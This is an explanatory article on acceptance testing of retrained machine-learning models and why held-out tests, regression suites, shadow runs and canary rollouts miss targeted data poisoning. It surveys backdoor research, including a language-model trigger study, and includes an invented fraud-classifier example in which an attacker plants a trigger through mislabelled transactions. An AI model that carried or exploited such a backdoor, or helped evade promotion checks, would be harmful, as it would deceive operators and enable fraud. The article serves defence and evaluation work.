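# Acceptance testing of retrained models and why it misses targeted data poisoning

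## The promotion decision and the attack it has to withstand

As the world changes, the examples a machine-learning model learned from go out of date, so its operators retrain it on recent data, sometimes every day. Each time, they use a set of checks, called acceptance testing, to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. These checks are good at catching accidents, such as a broken data feed or a training run that went wrong, but deliberate tampering with the training data is harder to catch because the attacker can choose an error that none of the checks measure.

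The production model is the version now serving users, and the candidate is the newly retrained version. Promotion replaces the production model with the candidate. The promotion gate is the full set of tests and approvals that the candidate must pass first. A large company has many candidates to test. Uber runs more than 20,000 training jobs a month and has thousands of models in production, many of which it retrains daily or weekly, according to its October 2025 engineering post *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*. Each training run at Uber produces a standard report on data quality, the weight of each input feature and offline performance, which reviewers use to judge whether the model is ready.

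### One retraining cycle

Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to operating machine-learning systems, describes the usual retraining cycle. The cycle starts on a schedule, at an operator's request, when new data arrives, or when the production model's performance drops. Software then checks the format of the new data. If expected features are missing or unexpected ones appear, the cycle stops and people investigate. The guide treats a marked shift in the statistics of the values as a sign that patterns in the world have changed and that the model needs retraining. Data in the right format therefore tends to go through to training even when its values look unusual.

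A retrained candidate model usually goes through four tests. In the held-out test, the team compares the candidate's score with the production model's on labelled examples kept out of training, both overall and on slices. Slices are defined subgroups of inputs, such as the customers in one region. The regression suite is a fixed list of inputs, each with an output that every new version must still produce. In a shadow deployment, the candidate runs on copies of live requests, but users see only the production model's answers. In a canary rollout, the candidate answers a small share of live traffic, and the operators raise that share in steps if nothing goes wrong.

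If a candidate fails, the production model stays in service. If trouble appears only after promotion, the operators can still replace the model. AWS's *Continuous deployment*, a checklist from Amazon's cloud business, distinguishes a rollback, which restores an earlier version, from a fallback, which substitutes a simple hand-made rule for the model. Uber's platform automatically restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use cross a threshold during the rollout. Such thresholds detect a model that is failing broadly or straining the servers, but not one that answers promptly and is wrong about one rare kind of payment.

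### Poisoning that lowers accuracy and poisoning that does not

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. Data poisoning is the kind in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. The earliest known case was in 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Another early attack targeted spam filters with junk mail containing long runs of words from legitimate messages, so that the retrained filter began to block legitimate mail too.

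Both attacks aimed to make the whole model useless, which security researchers call availability poisoning. NIST observes that it usually shows up as a large drop in the standard performance figures. A promotion gate handles this case well because the candidate scores far below the production model, so the team rejects it.

Targeted poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model errs only on inputs the attacker cares about. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) uses two distributions to distinguish it precisely from an availability attack. The attacker wants the model to fail on the target distribution and keep working on the collateral distribution. An availability attack targets the whole distribution of ordinary inputs and has no collateral distribution. Every targeted attack has one, and the attacker tries to keep the damage there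 close to zero. The attacker therefore also wants the model to score well on ordinary data.

A backdoor is targeted poisoning in which the wrong behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or feature chosen by the attacker. The collateral distribution is all of D, and the target distribution is D with the trigger added to every input. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, after which the classifier assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. In a payment record or an insurance claim, the trigger has to be a value, or a combination of values, in the record's fields. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) used values outside the range found in real records, so that the trigger would not occur by accident. *Backdoor attacks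 on DNN and GBDT* (2024), an insurance case study, tested neural networks and decision-tree models with uncommon but realistic values. According to the case study, a backdoor with a realistic trigger is hard to distinguish from an attack without a trigger.

Other attackers want the model to get particular inputs wrong, such as one person's loan application or one file. The target distribution is then a short list of those inputs, and the collateral distribution is everything else. The attacker doesn't have to alter the input when the model sees it, but must know exactly what it will be when poisoning the data. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes these attacks as harder to detect because overall performance hardly drops. It also criticises reporting only an average success rate, which hides how much harder some inputs are to attack than others.

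An attacker can also target a small subgroup of inputs, rather than a single input or all of them. Jagielski and colleagues introduced this attack, defining the subgroup by shared features or by closeness in the model's internal representation. The attacker does not need a trigger or a list of cases, because the error extends to members of the group that did not exist when the poisoning took place. In one of their image experiments, 126 added examples produced an error rate of 74% in one subgroup, while accuracy elsewhere was similar to that of a clean model. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability varied widely between subgroups of the same census-based dataset.

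The terminology varies between sources. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) lists targeted and backdoor attacks as separate classes, as NIST does. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, which is the broader sense of the definition above.

### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two figures describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If f is the classifier, t the answer the attacker wants, and Pert(x) the input x with the trigger added, then:

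- clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ], for inputs x with correct answers y drawn from D;
- attack success rate = Pr[ f(Pert(x)) = t ], for inputs drawn from D whose correct answer is not t.

The two probabilities refer to different inputs, so both can be close to 100% in the same model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used both measures on language models that they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. Clean accuracy was the share of prompts without the trigger for which the output did not switch language, and attack success was the share of prompts with the trigger for which it did. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs that stay normal when the prompt contains a trigger similar to the real one. When this share is high, a defender who guesses a trigger close to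 the real one will usually see normal output and fail to detect the backdoor.

A researcher who planted the backdoor can compute all of these. The person deciding whether to promote the model does not know the trigger, so they can compute only clean-data metrics, which measure performance on ordinary inputs.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model states what an attacker wants and can do. The attacker here contributes some of the training data but does not run the training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *SCR*, a paper on finding poisoned examples. Their malicious contributor can change the images it supplies and, where the attack requires it, their labels, but has no control over the model or the training procedure. Jagielski and colleagues restrict the attacker further, to adding new examples that the developers collect along with many honest ones.

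This leaves out an insider who edits the training code or replaces the finished model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, recommends checksums and signed checkpoints against replacement. They are worth having, but they do nothing against poisoned data, because a model trained on that data is still the file that training produced and so passes the checksum.

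Outsiders can reach training data in several ways. *AI Integrity* describes systems that learn from their users, where an attacker could shift a model's behaviour through the feedback mechanism without breaking into anything. Antivirus makers also train detectors on suspicious files they collect from outside. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) added doctored files to such a detector's training set and substantially reduced the share of malware it caught. A held-out test could reveal such a loss, so their experiment is better evidence that outsiders can get poisoned data into training than that the damage would go undetected.

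Banks that retrain their fraud detectors are exposed in a similar way. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated an attack on periodically retrained detectors, using real transfers from an Italian bank and synthetic frauds. The attacker controls some customers' accounts, builds an imitation of the bank's detector, and submits only the frauds that the imitation accepts. The attacker cannot change the labels, which the bank assigns, but a fraud that the real detector also accepts is recorded as a legitimate payment. The detector is then retrained on that error, and the attacker can raise the amounts. When the attacker knew little or nothing about the detector, the bank caught between 55% and 91% of the attacks. Even so, the attacks lasted long enough for the attacker to steal between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the setting. This attack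 moves the detector's boundary gradually and plants no trigger, but it shows that an outsider can get wrongly labelled examples into a bank's training set.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) takes the opposite view, arguing that training sets are generally not accessible online and that banks process so many transactions a day that even numerous fraudsters working in parallel could hardly inject enough to matter. This argument has force against an attacker who wants to shift the model as a whole. It has less force against a backdoor, if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found this pattern in language models, where 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents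 were too few. A fraud classifier is a very different kind of model, so the finding does not settle the question for banks, but it does make transaction volume alone a poor reason for leaving the attack out of the threat model.

### Three claims a promotion record may have to support

A promotion record is the file of results and signatures that remains after the decision. People may later rely on it for any of these claims:

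- **Claim A:** the candidate is no worse than the production model on ordinary inputs.
- **Claim B:** the candidate still handles the known cases correctly.
- **Claim C:** the candidate contains no behaviour chosen by an attacker.

Claim A is about an average and tolerates individual errors, so a sample of ordinary inputs can support it. Claim B covers a finite list, which the team can run in full. Claim C is about inputs that someone else chooses, perhaps after testing, and one working trigger makes it false. The held-out test, shadow deployment and canary rollout provide evidence about claim A, and the regression suite provides evidence about claim B. None of them addresses claim C directly, but people can easily read a signature under "approved for production" as covering it.

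Safety engineers keep such readings apart by separating claim, evidence and argument. The claim is the statement somebody wants to rely on. The evidence is what the team observed, such as the candidate classifying 98% of the held-out transactions correctly. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For claim A, the argument is that the held-out transactions resemble those customers will send and the production model scored about the same on them, so the candidate is no worse on ordinary inputs. The same evidence does not support claim C, because that argument would need the held-out transactions to include the ones the attacker intends to send.

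### A running example

A payment company uses a classifier to separate fraudulent transactions from legitimate ones and retrains it every week. The company and its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary transactions | 98% |
| Newly labelled transactions in each weekly retraining | 200,000 |
| Of these, transactions from the attacker | 200 (0.1%) |
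| Held-out examples | 20,000 |
| Regression cases | 500 |
| Shadow requests | 1,000,000 |
| Canary requests | 5,000 |
| Frequency of the trigger in ordinary transactions | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The attacker opens accounts on both sides of a payment and sends 200 transactions between them. The transactions look like fraud in most respects, and all of them carry the trigger, an odd but valid combination of field values. Nobody disputes them, so the company labels them legitimate. The combination occurs naturally in one in a million transactions, so the attacker's are practically the only examples of it in the week's data. If the attack works, the candidate learns to approve any transaction that carries the trigger, and the attacker can later add it to payments from stolen cards.

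Some of these choices are simplifications. Fraud is rare, so a real team would look at the share of frauds caught and the number of false alarms before plain accuracy. The example also assumes that the held-out transactions are ordinary ones, with none from the attacker. The attack is small, with 200 poisoned transactions in 200,000, or 0.1%. *CatBack* (2025) reports success rates of up to 100% on tabular data with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, ten times the share assumed here.

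## Held-out tests and regression suites

The team runs the held-out test and the regression suite before the candidate model receives live requests. The held-out result always has a margin of error because it comes from a sample, whereas the regression suite is a finite list of cases that the team can run in full.

### How many labelled examples the held-out test needs

Accuracy on a sample can differ by luck from the accuracy the candidate would have on all inputs of the same kind. The team therefore has to choose two numbers before the test. The tolerance, ε, is the largest error in the measurement that the team will accept. The error probability, δ, is the chance that the measurement is off by more than that anyway, and 1 − δ is the reliability of the test. The number of labelled examples needed is then:

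n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Each of n independent examples scores 1 if the candidate answers correctly and 0 if not. The chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is then at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, apply Hoeffding's inequality in a system that automatically passes or fails each new version of a model, much as software teams test every change to their code. Their example uses a tolerance of one accuracy point and a reliability of 0.9999. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.0001 and ln(1/δ) ≈ 9.21, the test needs 9.21 / 0.0002, or about 46,000 labels. Tightening the tolerance requires far more additional labels than raising the reliability.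 Halving the tolerance to half a point quadruples the labels needed, to about 184,000, while making the error probability ten times smaller adds only about 11,500.

The formula covers errors in one direction, here a measured accuracy that is too high. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) uses ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ) to guarantee both directions, which raises the number to about 49,500.

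The payment company has 20,000 held-out transactions, so it can solve the formula for the tolerance, ε. At a reliability of 0.9999, ε is the square root of 9.21 / 40,000, or about 1.5 points. If the candidate scores 98%, the company can conclude that the model's true accuracy is at least 96.5%. This margin is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for a model of any accuracy, and results vary most for a model that is right half the time. The usual normal approximation uses the observed 98% and gives a margin of about 0.4 points at the same reliability, or 0.2 points either way at the more common 95%. A promotion record should therefore state the method and the reliability along with the margin.

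The margin also depends on which examples a metric uses. If one transaction in 200 is fraudulent, the held-out set contains about 100 frauds, and the share of frauds caught is measured on only those 100. Hoeffding's margin for that share is 21 points at a reliability of 0.9999, so a team's estimate of the metric it cares about most can be much rougher than its estimate of accuracy.

### Comparing the candidate with the production model

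Claim A, that the candidate is no worse than the production model on ordinary inputs, compares two models. In ease.ml/ci, a team writes its conditions for promotion using three variables: the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy, and churn, which is the share of predictions that change between them. One condition might be that the new accuracy exceeds the old by 0.02, and another that churn stays below 0.1, each with a tolerance of 0.01.

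The tolerance leaves some results undecided. In the accuracy condition, a measured gain above three points passes and a gain below one point fails. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team has to choose in advance whether the system accepts or rejects a model whose gain falls in between. A promotion gate would normally reject it, because the production model can stay in service while the team gathers more labels.

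Measuring the two models' accuracies separately makes the estimate of their difference less precise than it could be, because the margins of error add up. With 20,000 examples and a reliability of 0.9999, the payment company could estimate the difference only to within about 3.1 points. But the models can differ in accuracy only where their answers differ, so only the changed predictions contribute uncertainty. If the company knows that churn is at most 1%, the margin on the difference shrinks to about 0.3 points. It can measure churn without labels by comparing the models' answers.

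The same reasoning reduces the number of labels needed. When two models differ on at most 10% of inputs, Renggli and colleagues label only the inputs on which they differ, about 2,200 per release for a tolerance of one point. Skipping the other labels doesn't affect the comparison of accuracies, but it means that nobody examines the inputs on which the models agree. If the production model already contains a backdoor, the candidate may share it, and the inputs that activate it would be among those that nobody labels.

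### Reusing one test set

The calculation of 46,000 labels assumes that the team uses the test set once, but teams reuse it for many releases because labels are expensive. Each reuse adds another chance of a misleading result, and developers may also learn from the results which changes raise the score.

Renggli and colleagues distinguish two cases for a team that tests 32 releases on the same test set. If the developers never learn whether a candidate passed, the candidates do not depend on the test set, and the team can divide the permitted error probability δ among them, using δ/32 for each. If the developers do learn the result, they can design the next candidate in response to it. After 32 pass-or-fail results there are 2³² possible histories, about 4.3 billion, and each could have led to a different model. The test has to be reliable for all of them, so it uses δ/2³². The required test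 set size depends only on the logarithm of this number, so the increase is manageable.

| Use of the test set | Error probability per test | Labels for a tolerance of one point | Tolerance with 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | δ | about 46,000 | 1.5 points |
| 32 releases, results withheld from developers | δ/32 | about 63,000 | 1.8 points |
| 32 releases, pass or fail reported | δ/2³² | about 157,000 | 2.8 points |
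| 32 releases, a fresh set each time | δ/32 | about 2 million in total | not applicable |

The figures in the table are all for one model's accuracy at a reliability of 0.9999. A team can also report failures freely and replace the test set as soon as a candidate passes, which keeps the requirement at 63,000 labels per set. This works well when passes are rare, but in weekly retraining most candidates pass, so the company would need a new set almost every week.

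Which row applies depends on how the company works. If the software trains each candidate from scratch by the same recipe, and nobody changes the recipe after seeing the results, the situation is close to the one where results are withheld. Once an engineer adjusts the features because last week's candidate failed, the larger figure applies. To limit what developers can learn, Hubis and colleagues encrypt the test set so that only the people who label it can read it. Their system signals that a new test set is needed when it can no longer guarantee the chosen tolerance.

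Seeing detailed results makes a held-out test less reliable than seeing only pass or fail. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this effect by running correct and faulty versions of the same evaluation on 2,047 datasets. He compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Choosing between models by their held-out results inflated the reported AUC by 0.040 on average, with inflation in 92% of datasets. Picking the luckiest random seed inflated it by 0.045, although this effect vanished once a dataset had 5,000 rows. The payment company has far more rows, so it should worry less about lucky seeds than about engineers who try many configurations against the same held-out set.

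The risk is greater when software proposes the candidates. *ReForge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly revises algorithms for streaming video. The model derives its revision from 16 recorded episodes, and the acceptance test uses the same 16. The model also receives the scores of its earlier attempts. The paper acknowledges that passing this test does not show whether a revision works on the whole network or only on those episodes, so its evaluation uses other episodes from the same network.

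### Random samples and later samples

The sample-size formula assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model will receive. Renggli and his colleagues acknowledge in both papers that their system cannot detect when this stops being true, so the team testing the model has to choose representative examples to hold out.

In a random split, the team shuffles all the labelled data and sets some aside for testing. In a later-in-time split, it trains on data up to a certain date and tests on later data. A promoted model will run on next week's transactions, so the later-in-time split is closer to its task.

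A random split can make a model look much better than it is. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) describes models that predict how long jobs will run on a shared computing system. Random splits gave high scores because the same users, groups and applications appeared in both the training and the test data. When tested on jobs from a later period, the best model explained only about 24% of the variation in running times. A random split of payment data creates the same overlap, because a customer who pays the same shop every week will have payments in both sets. The company can check for this with a separate test on customers whose payments were all left out of training.

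The difference can be smaller. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth found that a random split overstated AUC by 0.023 on average, and the effect was close to zero on datasets without real change over time. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), a case study of automated inspection, recommends checking the data for changes over time before splitting them, or at least using the latest examples as the test set. Fraud patterns change because fraudsters adapt, so a payment company has little reason to start with a random split.

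Any other choice that depends on the test data weakens the result in the same way. For example, a company using a fraud classifier has to set the score above which it blocks a payment. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) criticises evaluations that set such thresholds using the final test data, because a deployed detector would not have that information. The company should set the threshold using data from a separate, earlier period.

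Testing on later data has its own drawbacks. Customers have had the least time to dispute the newest transactions, so the labels on those transactions are the least reliable. The newest transactions are also the most useful for training, so some teams run the test and then retrain on everything, including the held-out days. The model they promote is therefore not the one they tested. The test result applies to it only if adding those last few days of data made no important difference, which would be false if an attacker had poisoned them.

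### A held-out set from the attacker's own stream

In the payment example, the held-out set contains only ordinary transactions. Suppose instead that the company draws its 20,000 held-out transactions at random from the 200,000 it has just labelled. On average, 20 of the attacker's 200 transactions will end up in the held-out set and 180 will stay in the training data. All 20 have the label "legitimate", because nobody disputed them.

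A candidate that has learned the backdoor approves these 20 transactions, and the test counts 20 correct answers. A clean candidate may flag them as fraud, because they look like fraud in most respects, and the test then counts 20 errors. The contaminated test can therefore favour the poisoned candidate, which the company should reject, by up to 0.1 points.

Testing on later transactions solves this only if the attacker stopped before the cut-off date. If the attacker sends transactions every week, they will appear in both the training and test data. Removing duplicates may not help either, because the attacker can vary the amounts and times while keeping the trigger. Roth found that copies of test rows in the training data inflate scores most for models that can memorise individual examples, such as decision trees. Transactions that share an unusual combination of values could have a similar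 effect even if they aren't exact copies.

The company can reduce the risk by collecting the held-out set and its labels separately. It could have investigators examine a random sample of transactions without relying on whether anybody disputed them. If the investigators recognise the attacker's 20 transactions as fraud, the backdoored candidate's approvals of them count as errors. These would lower its accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is well within the margin of error. Somebody would still have to read the individual errors to notice what they have in common.

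### Regression cases and behavioural tests

A regression suite usually grows out of experience. When the payment company discovers a type of fraud the model missed, it adds examples to the suite so that later versions have to catch them. Other cases cover transactions the model must never block, such as an ordinary salary payment. If the candidate gives the required answer on all 500 cases, claim B is true for that list.

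The 500 correct answers can't be used to estimate the error rate on other transactions, because the engineers chose these cases for their importance and may have kept adjusting the model until it passed. In a random sample, 500 correct answers out of 500 would support an error rate below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

Behavioural tests extend a list of cases by turning each requirement into a rule that can generate many examples. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced the approach for language-processing models under the name CheckList, borrowing ideas from software testing. It has three types of test:

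- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A sentiment classifier should recognise "I didn't love the food" as negative, and a template can produce the same sentence with other verbs and objects.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter. Replacing one city's name with another should leave the predicted sentiment the same.
- A directional test changes something that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

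Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the input. A payment company could check that changing a customer's name doesn't affect the fraud score, or that reporting a card as stolen never lowers it.

These tests found serious errors in models with good held-out results. One model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested was 92.7% accurate on a standard sentiment dataset but failed on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". They also argue that a held-out set often has the same biases as the training data, so a model can score well by relying on those biases. In their user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. This is good evidence that structured tests uncover accidental weaknesses, which a tester can anticipate from how language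 works. A backdoor depends on a trigger that the attacker chose, and a tester has no comparable way to anticipate it.

Current practice for applications built on language models follows the same pattern. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen suite of core tasks and past failures, run whenever the team changes the model, the prompts or the documents the model consults. Because the wording of a correct answer can vary, the suite checks for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, instead of requiring identical text. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, group the tests by type of risk and block any update that scores below a set standard. In their exploratory trials, these targeted tests caught declines that overall metrics missed.

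Some evidence suggests that such gates catch known faults. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a gate on deliberately damaged versions of an application that handles support tickets. The gate rejected the removal of key safety instructions, which lowered the share of answers that complied with policy by more than 90 percentage points, and a subtler change that lowered it by as little as two points. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that over more than 20 internal releases in four weeks, no version that passed the gate later caused a rollback. However, the gate's own criteria defined what counted as a problem, so this record cannot reveal faults that the gate does not measure.

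Many of these suites use another language model to grade the answers, and that grader has to stay fixed too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of language models that score essays and found that agreement in scoring changed measurably in four. If a team updates the grader and the candidate together, it can't tell which update changed the results.

### Slices and false alarms

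An overall accuracy of 98% can hide a subgroup in which the model does badly, so teams also report results by slice. A payment company might slice by country, merchant type or account age. Using more slices leaves fewer examples in each one and adds more chances of a false alarm.

Suppose the company divides its 20,000 held-out transactions into 200 slices of 100 each, and the candidate's true accuracy is 98% in every slice. The average slice contains two errors, but about 5% of slices will have five or more by chance. If the company raises an alarm at five errors, it should expect about 10 false alarms. If every alarm blocked promotion, almost no candidate would pass.

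The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. Each of the 200 slices then gets 5% divided by 200, or 0.025%, and the alarm threshold rises from five errors to nine. The company now has less than a 5% chance of any false alarm, but a slice triggers an alarm only if its measured accuracy falls to 91% or lower. If the true error rate in one slice doubles from 2% to 4%, the chance of an alarm in that slice is 2% with the correction, compared with 37% without it.

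More labels would solve the problem, but collecting enough of them is usually unaffordable. Under the rule in ease.ml/ci, which divides δ among all the conditions, 200 slices need about 72,500 labels each, or 14.5 million in total, for a tolerance of one point at a reliability of 0.9999. Most of that total comes from needing a large sample in every slice, since dividing δ only raises the requirement per slice from 46,000 to 72,500.

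A cheaper method is to keep the sensitive threshold and retest the flagged slices on fresh examples. A second test at the same 5% level would leave an average of about 0.5 of the 10 false alarms. The team should also choose a few important slices in advance and label more examples from each, which protects the groups it has thought of. However, an attacker can target a subgroup that cuts across the team's slices, which spreads the errors thinly over many of them.

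### Negative flips and churn

Two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test examples. Accuracy and flips are related exactly:

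new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flip rate + positive flip rate

Accuracy therefore stays the same whenever the negative and positive flip rates are equal, however high they are. In the payment example, the production model and the candidate each make 400 errors on the 20,000 held-out transactions. If none of these errors coincide, the candidate has 400 negative flips and 400 positive ones, and churn is 4%. Every changed answer is a flip when there are only two possible answers, but when there are more, the candidate can also replace one wrong answer with another, which adds to churn without being a flip.

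Some negative flips appear even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the flips were evenly balanced. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports a rate of at least 1.55% after changes as small as a new random seed. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found negative flips across a standard collection of language tasks.

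A real upgrade can bring many more. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of several language models. Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on a difficult multiple-choice test, but it got 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, it missed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved. Sheng and Lu report a flip rate of 29.3% on the multiple-choice test because they divide by the number of questions the old model got right. Yan and colleagues' definition divides by all 3,000 questions, which gives 12.2%. A promotion record that gives a flip rate has to include the definition used.

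In security, a negative flip can let through an attack that the old model stopped. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated detectors on chronologically ordered data and found that up to 3–6% of the malware the old version had caught could get past the new one, so an attacker could reuse old malware. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to inputs where the old model resisted deliberate manipulation but the new one does not.

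Teams can reduce flips by changing how they train the new model. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on examples the old model had got right. In one image experiment, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ghiani and colleagues applied the same method to malware detectors and reduced negative flips by up to half. With fewer accidental flips, the remaining ones are also easier to review by hand.

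Negative flips are useful at the gate because reviewers can examine individual cases rather than just an average. If churn is 1% and accuracy is unchanged, the payment company has about 100 negative flips among its 20,000 held-out transactions, few enough for an investigator to read. To judge whether 100 is unusual, the company can retrain the production model on its old data with a different random seed and count the flips. It could also compare the count with those from earlier promotions. Finding flips still requires labels. Sheng and Lu tested whether the new model's confidence could identify them instead. On the multiple-choice test, confidence worked well among answers the old model was known to have right, but did little better than chance without that information.

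### The statement a pass supports

For the payment company, the tests support a statement about the candidate's average error and its answers on a known list. The statement depends on the held-out set being representative and having correct labels, and it leaves open how the candidate treats a trigger too rare to appear in the sample. If the company measures 98% accuracy on 20,000 held-out transactions that it has used only once, and the candidate passes the whole regression suite, the approver can sign the following:

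With 99.99% confidence, the candidate's average error rate is at most 3.5% on transactions drawn the same way as the held-out set. The candidate also gave the required answer on all 500 listed regression cases.

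## Shadow deployment and canary rollout

A candidate that passes the offline tests next runs on live requests, first in a shadow deployment and then in a canary rollout. These stages can reveal problems that don't appear in any stored dataset, but the team usually doesn't know the correct answers to the live requests while the stages are running.

### Running a shadow deployment

By October 2025, Uber was shadow testing models in over 75% of its critical online uses, where a model answers requests as they arrive, and it planned to reach 100% by the end of that year.

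*Shadow tests*, part of the documentation for Amazon's SageMaker machine-learning platform, describes the procedure. The platform loads the candidate alongside the production model and sends the candidate a copy of each incoming request in real time. Only the production model's answer goes back to the application that made the request. The team sets the length of the run, follows the results on a dashboard, and chooses whether to log or discard the candidate's answers. The team can measure speed and failed requests without logging the answers, but must log them to compare the two models' answers.

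A shadow run doesn't always cover all the traffic. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021), an earlier post about the same platform, explains that a team can copy every request or only those that meet certain criteria. Runs usually last days or weeks. A busy model makes millions of predictions, so the platform may log only a sample of them. It can also pause the shadow model when the servers are under heavy load, which would remove some of the busiest hours from the comparison. A promotion record should therefore state the dates of the run, how many requests the candidate answered, and how the platform selected them.

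The main benefit of a shadow run is that it tests the candidate on the requests customers are sending now, including kinds of payment that became common after the held-out period. It also tests the connection between the model and the systems around it. Suppose the training data give the age of an account in days, but the live system supplies it in months. The held-out score stays high because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, but the shadow run soon produces strange answers. Uber looks for such faults by comparing the input features computed offline with those computed online. Uber says that, with its continuous checks, regressions that used to linger for days now surface within hours, but its account concerns accidental faults.

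The third benefit is a test under real load, which shows whether the candidate answers quickly enough. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for reliability engineers, warns that copied traffic can distort this measurement. If the two models share a cache of recent results, the candidate can reuse results left by the other model's requests and appear faster than it would be on its own.

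### Disagreements without correct answers

Uber offers two kinds of shadow run. In one, teams write their own rules for comparing the models, which takes more work. The other runs by default for the uses that support it and mainly looks for prediction drift, a change in the overall distribution of a model's outputs. A common measure of drift is the population stability index, or PSI, which sorts the outputs into bins and compares the share in each:

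PSI = Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ) ln(cᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the production model's outputs that fall in bin i, and cᵢ is the candidate's share. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, says financial firms typically use 0.2 as the threshold for a significant shift, and criticises this threshold for lacking a theoretical basis.

The PSI can stay below 0.2 even when a rare output changes a lot. Suppose the payment company's production model blocks 2% of transactions and the candidate blocks only 1%. With one bin for blocked transactions and one for approved ones, the PSI is only about 0.007. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the candidate approves 10,000 payments that the production model blocks, and blocks 10,000 that it approves, the totals are the same and the PSI is zero. To find these cases, the team has to measure churn by comparing the two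 models' answers to each request.

With a churn of 2%, the company's 1,000,000 shadow requests produce 20,000 disagreements, nearly all of them from ordinary retraining. The trigger occurs naturally in about one transaction in a million, so the log should contain about one triggered transaction, and may contain none. If the production model also approves that payment, the two models agree and it doesn't appear among the disagreements. Otherwise, it is one of 20,000. An investigator who spent five minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours, and a random sample of 500 would have a 2.5% chance of including it.

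Sorting the disagreements works better than sampling them. In this attack, the candidate approves a payment that the production model blocks, and the backdoor probably lowers the fraud score a lot, so an investigator could start with the largest drops. But the investigator still has to notice that something is wrong with a single payment. Without a correct label for that payment, they could just as naturally conclude that the candidate has fixed a false alarm.

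The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that the production model already has. Solozobov points out that disagreement stays low when both models learned from the same biased data.

### Running a canary rollout

In a canary rollout, the candidate's answers take effect. AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* describes the sequence on SageMaker:

1. The platform starts a new group of servers running the candidate, while the old group continues to run the production model.
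2. It sends part of the traffic, such as 25%, to the new group.
3. The team's alarms monitor the new group during a waiting time known as the baking period.
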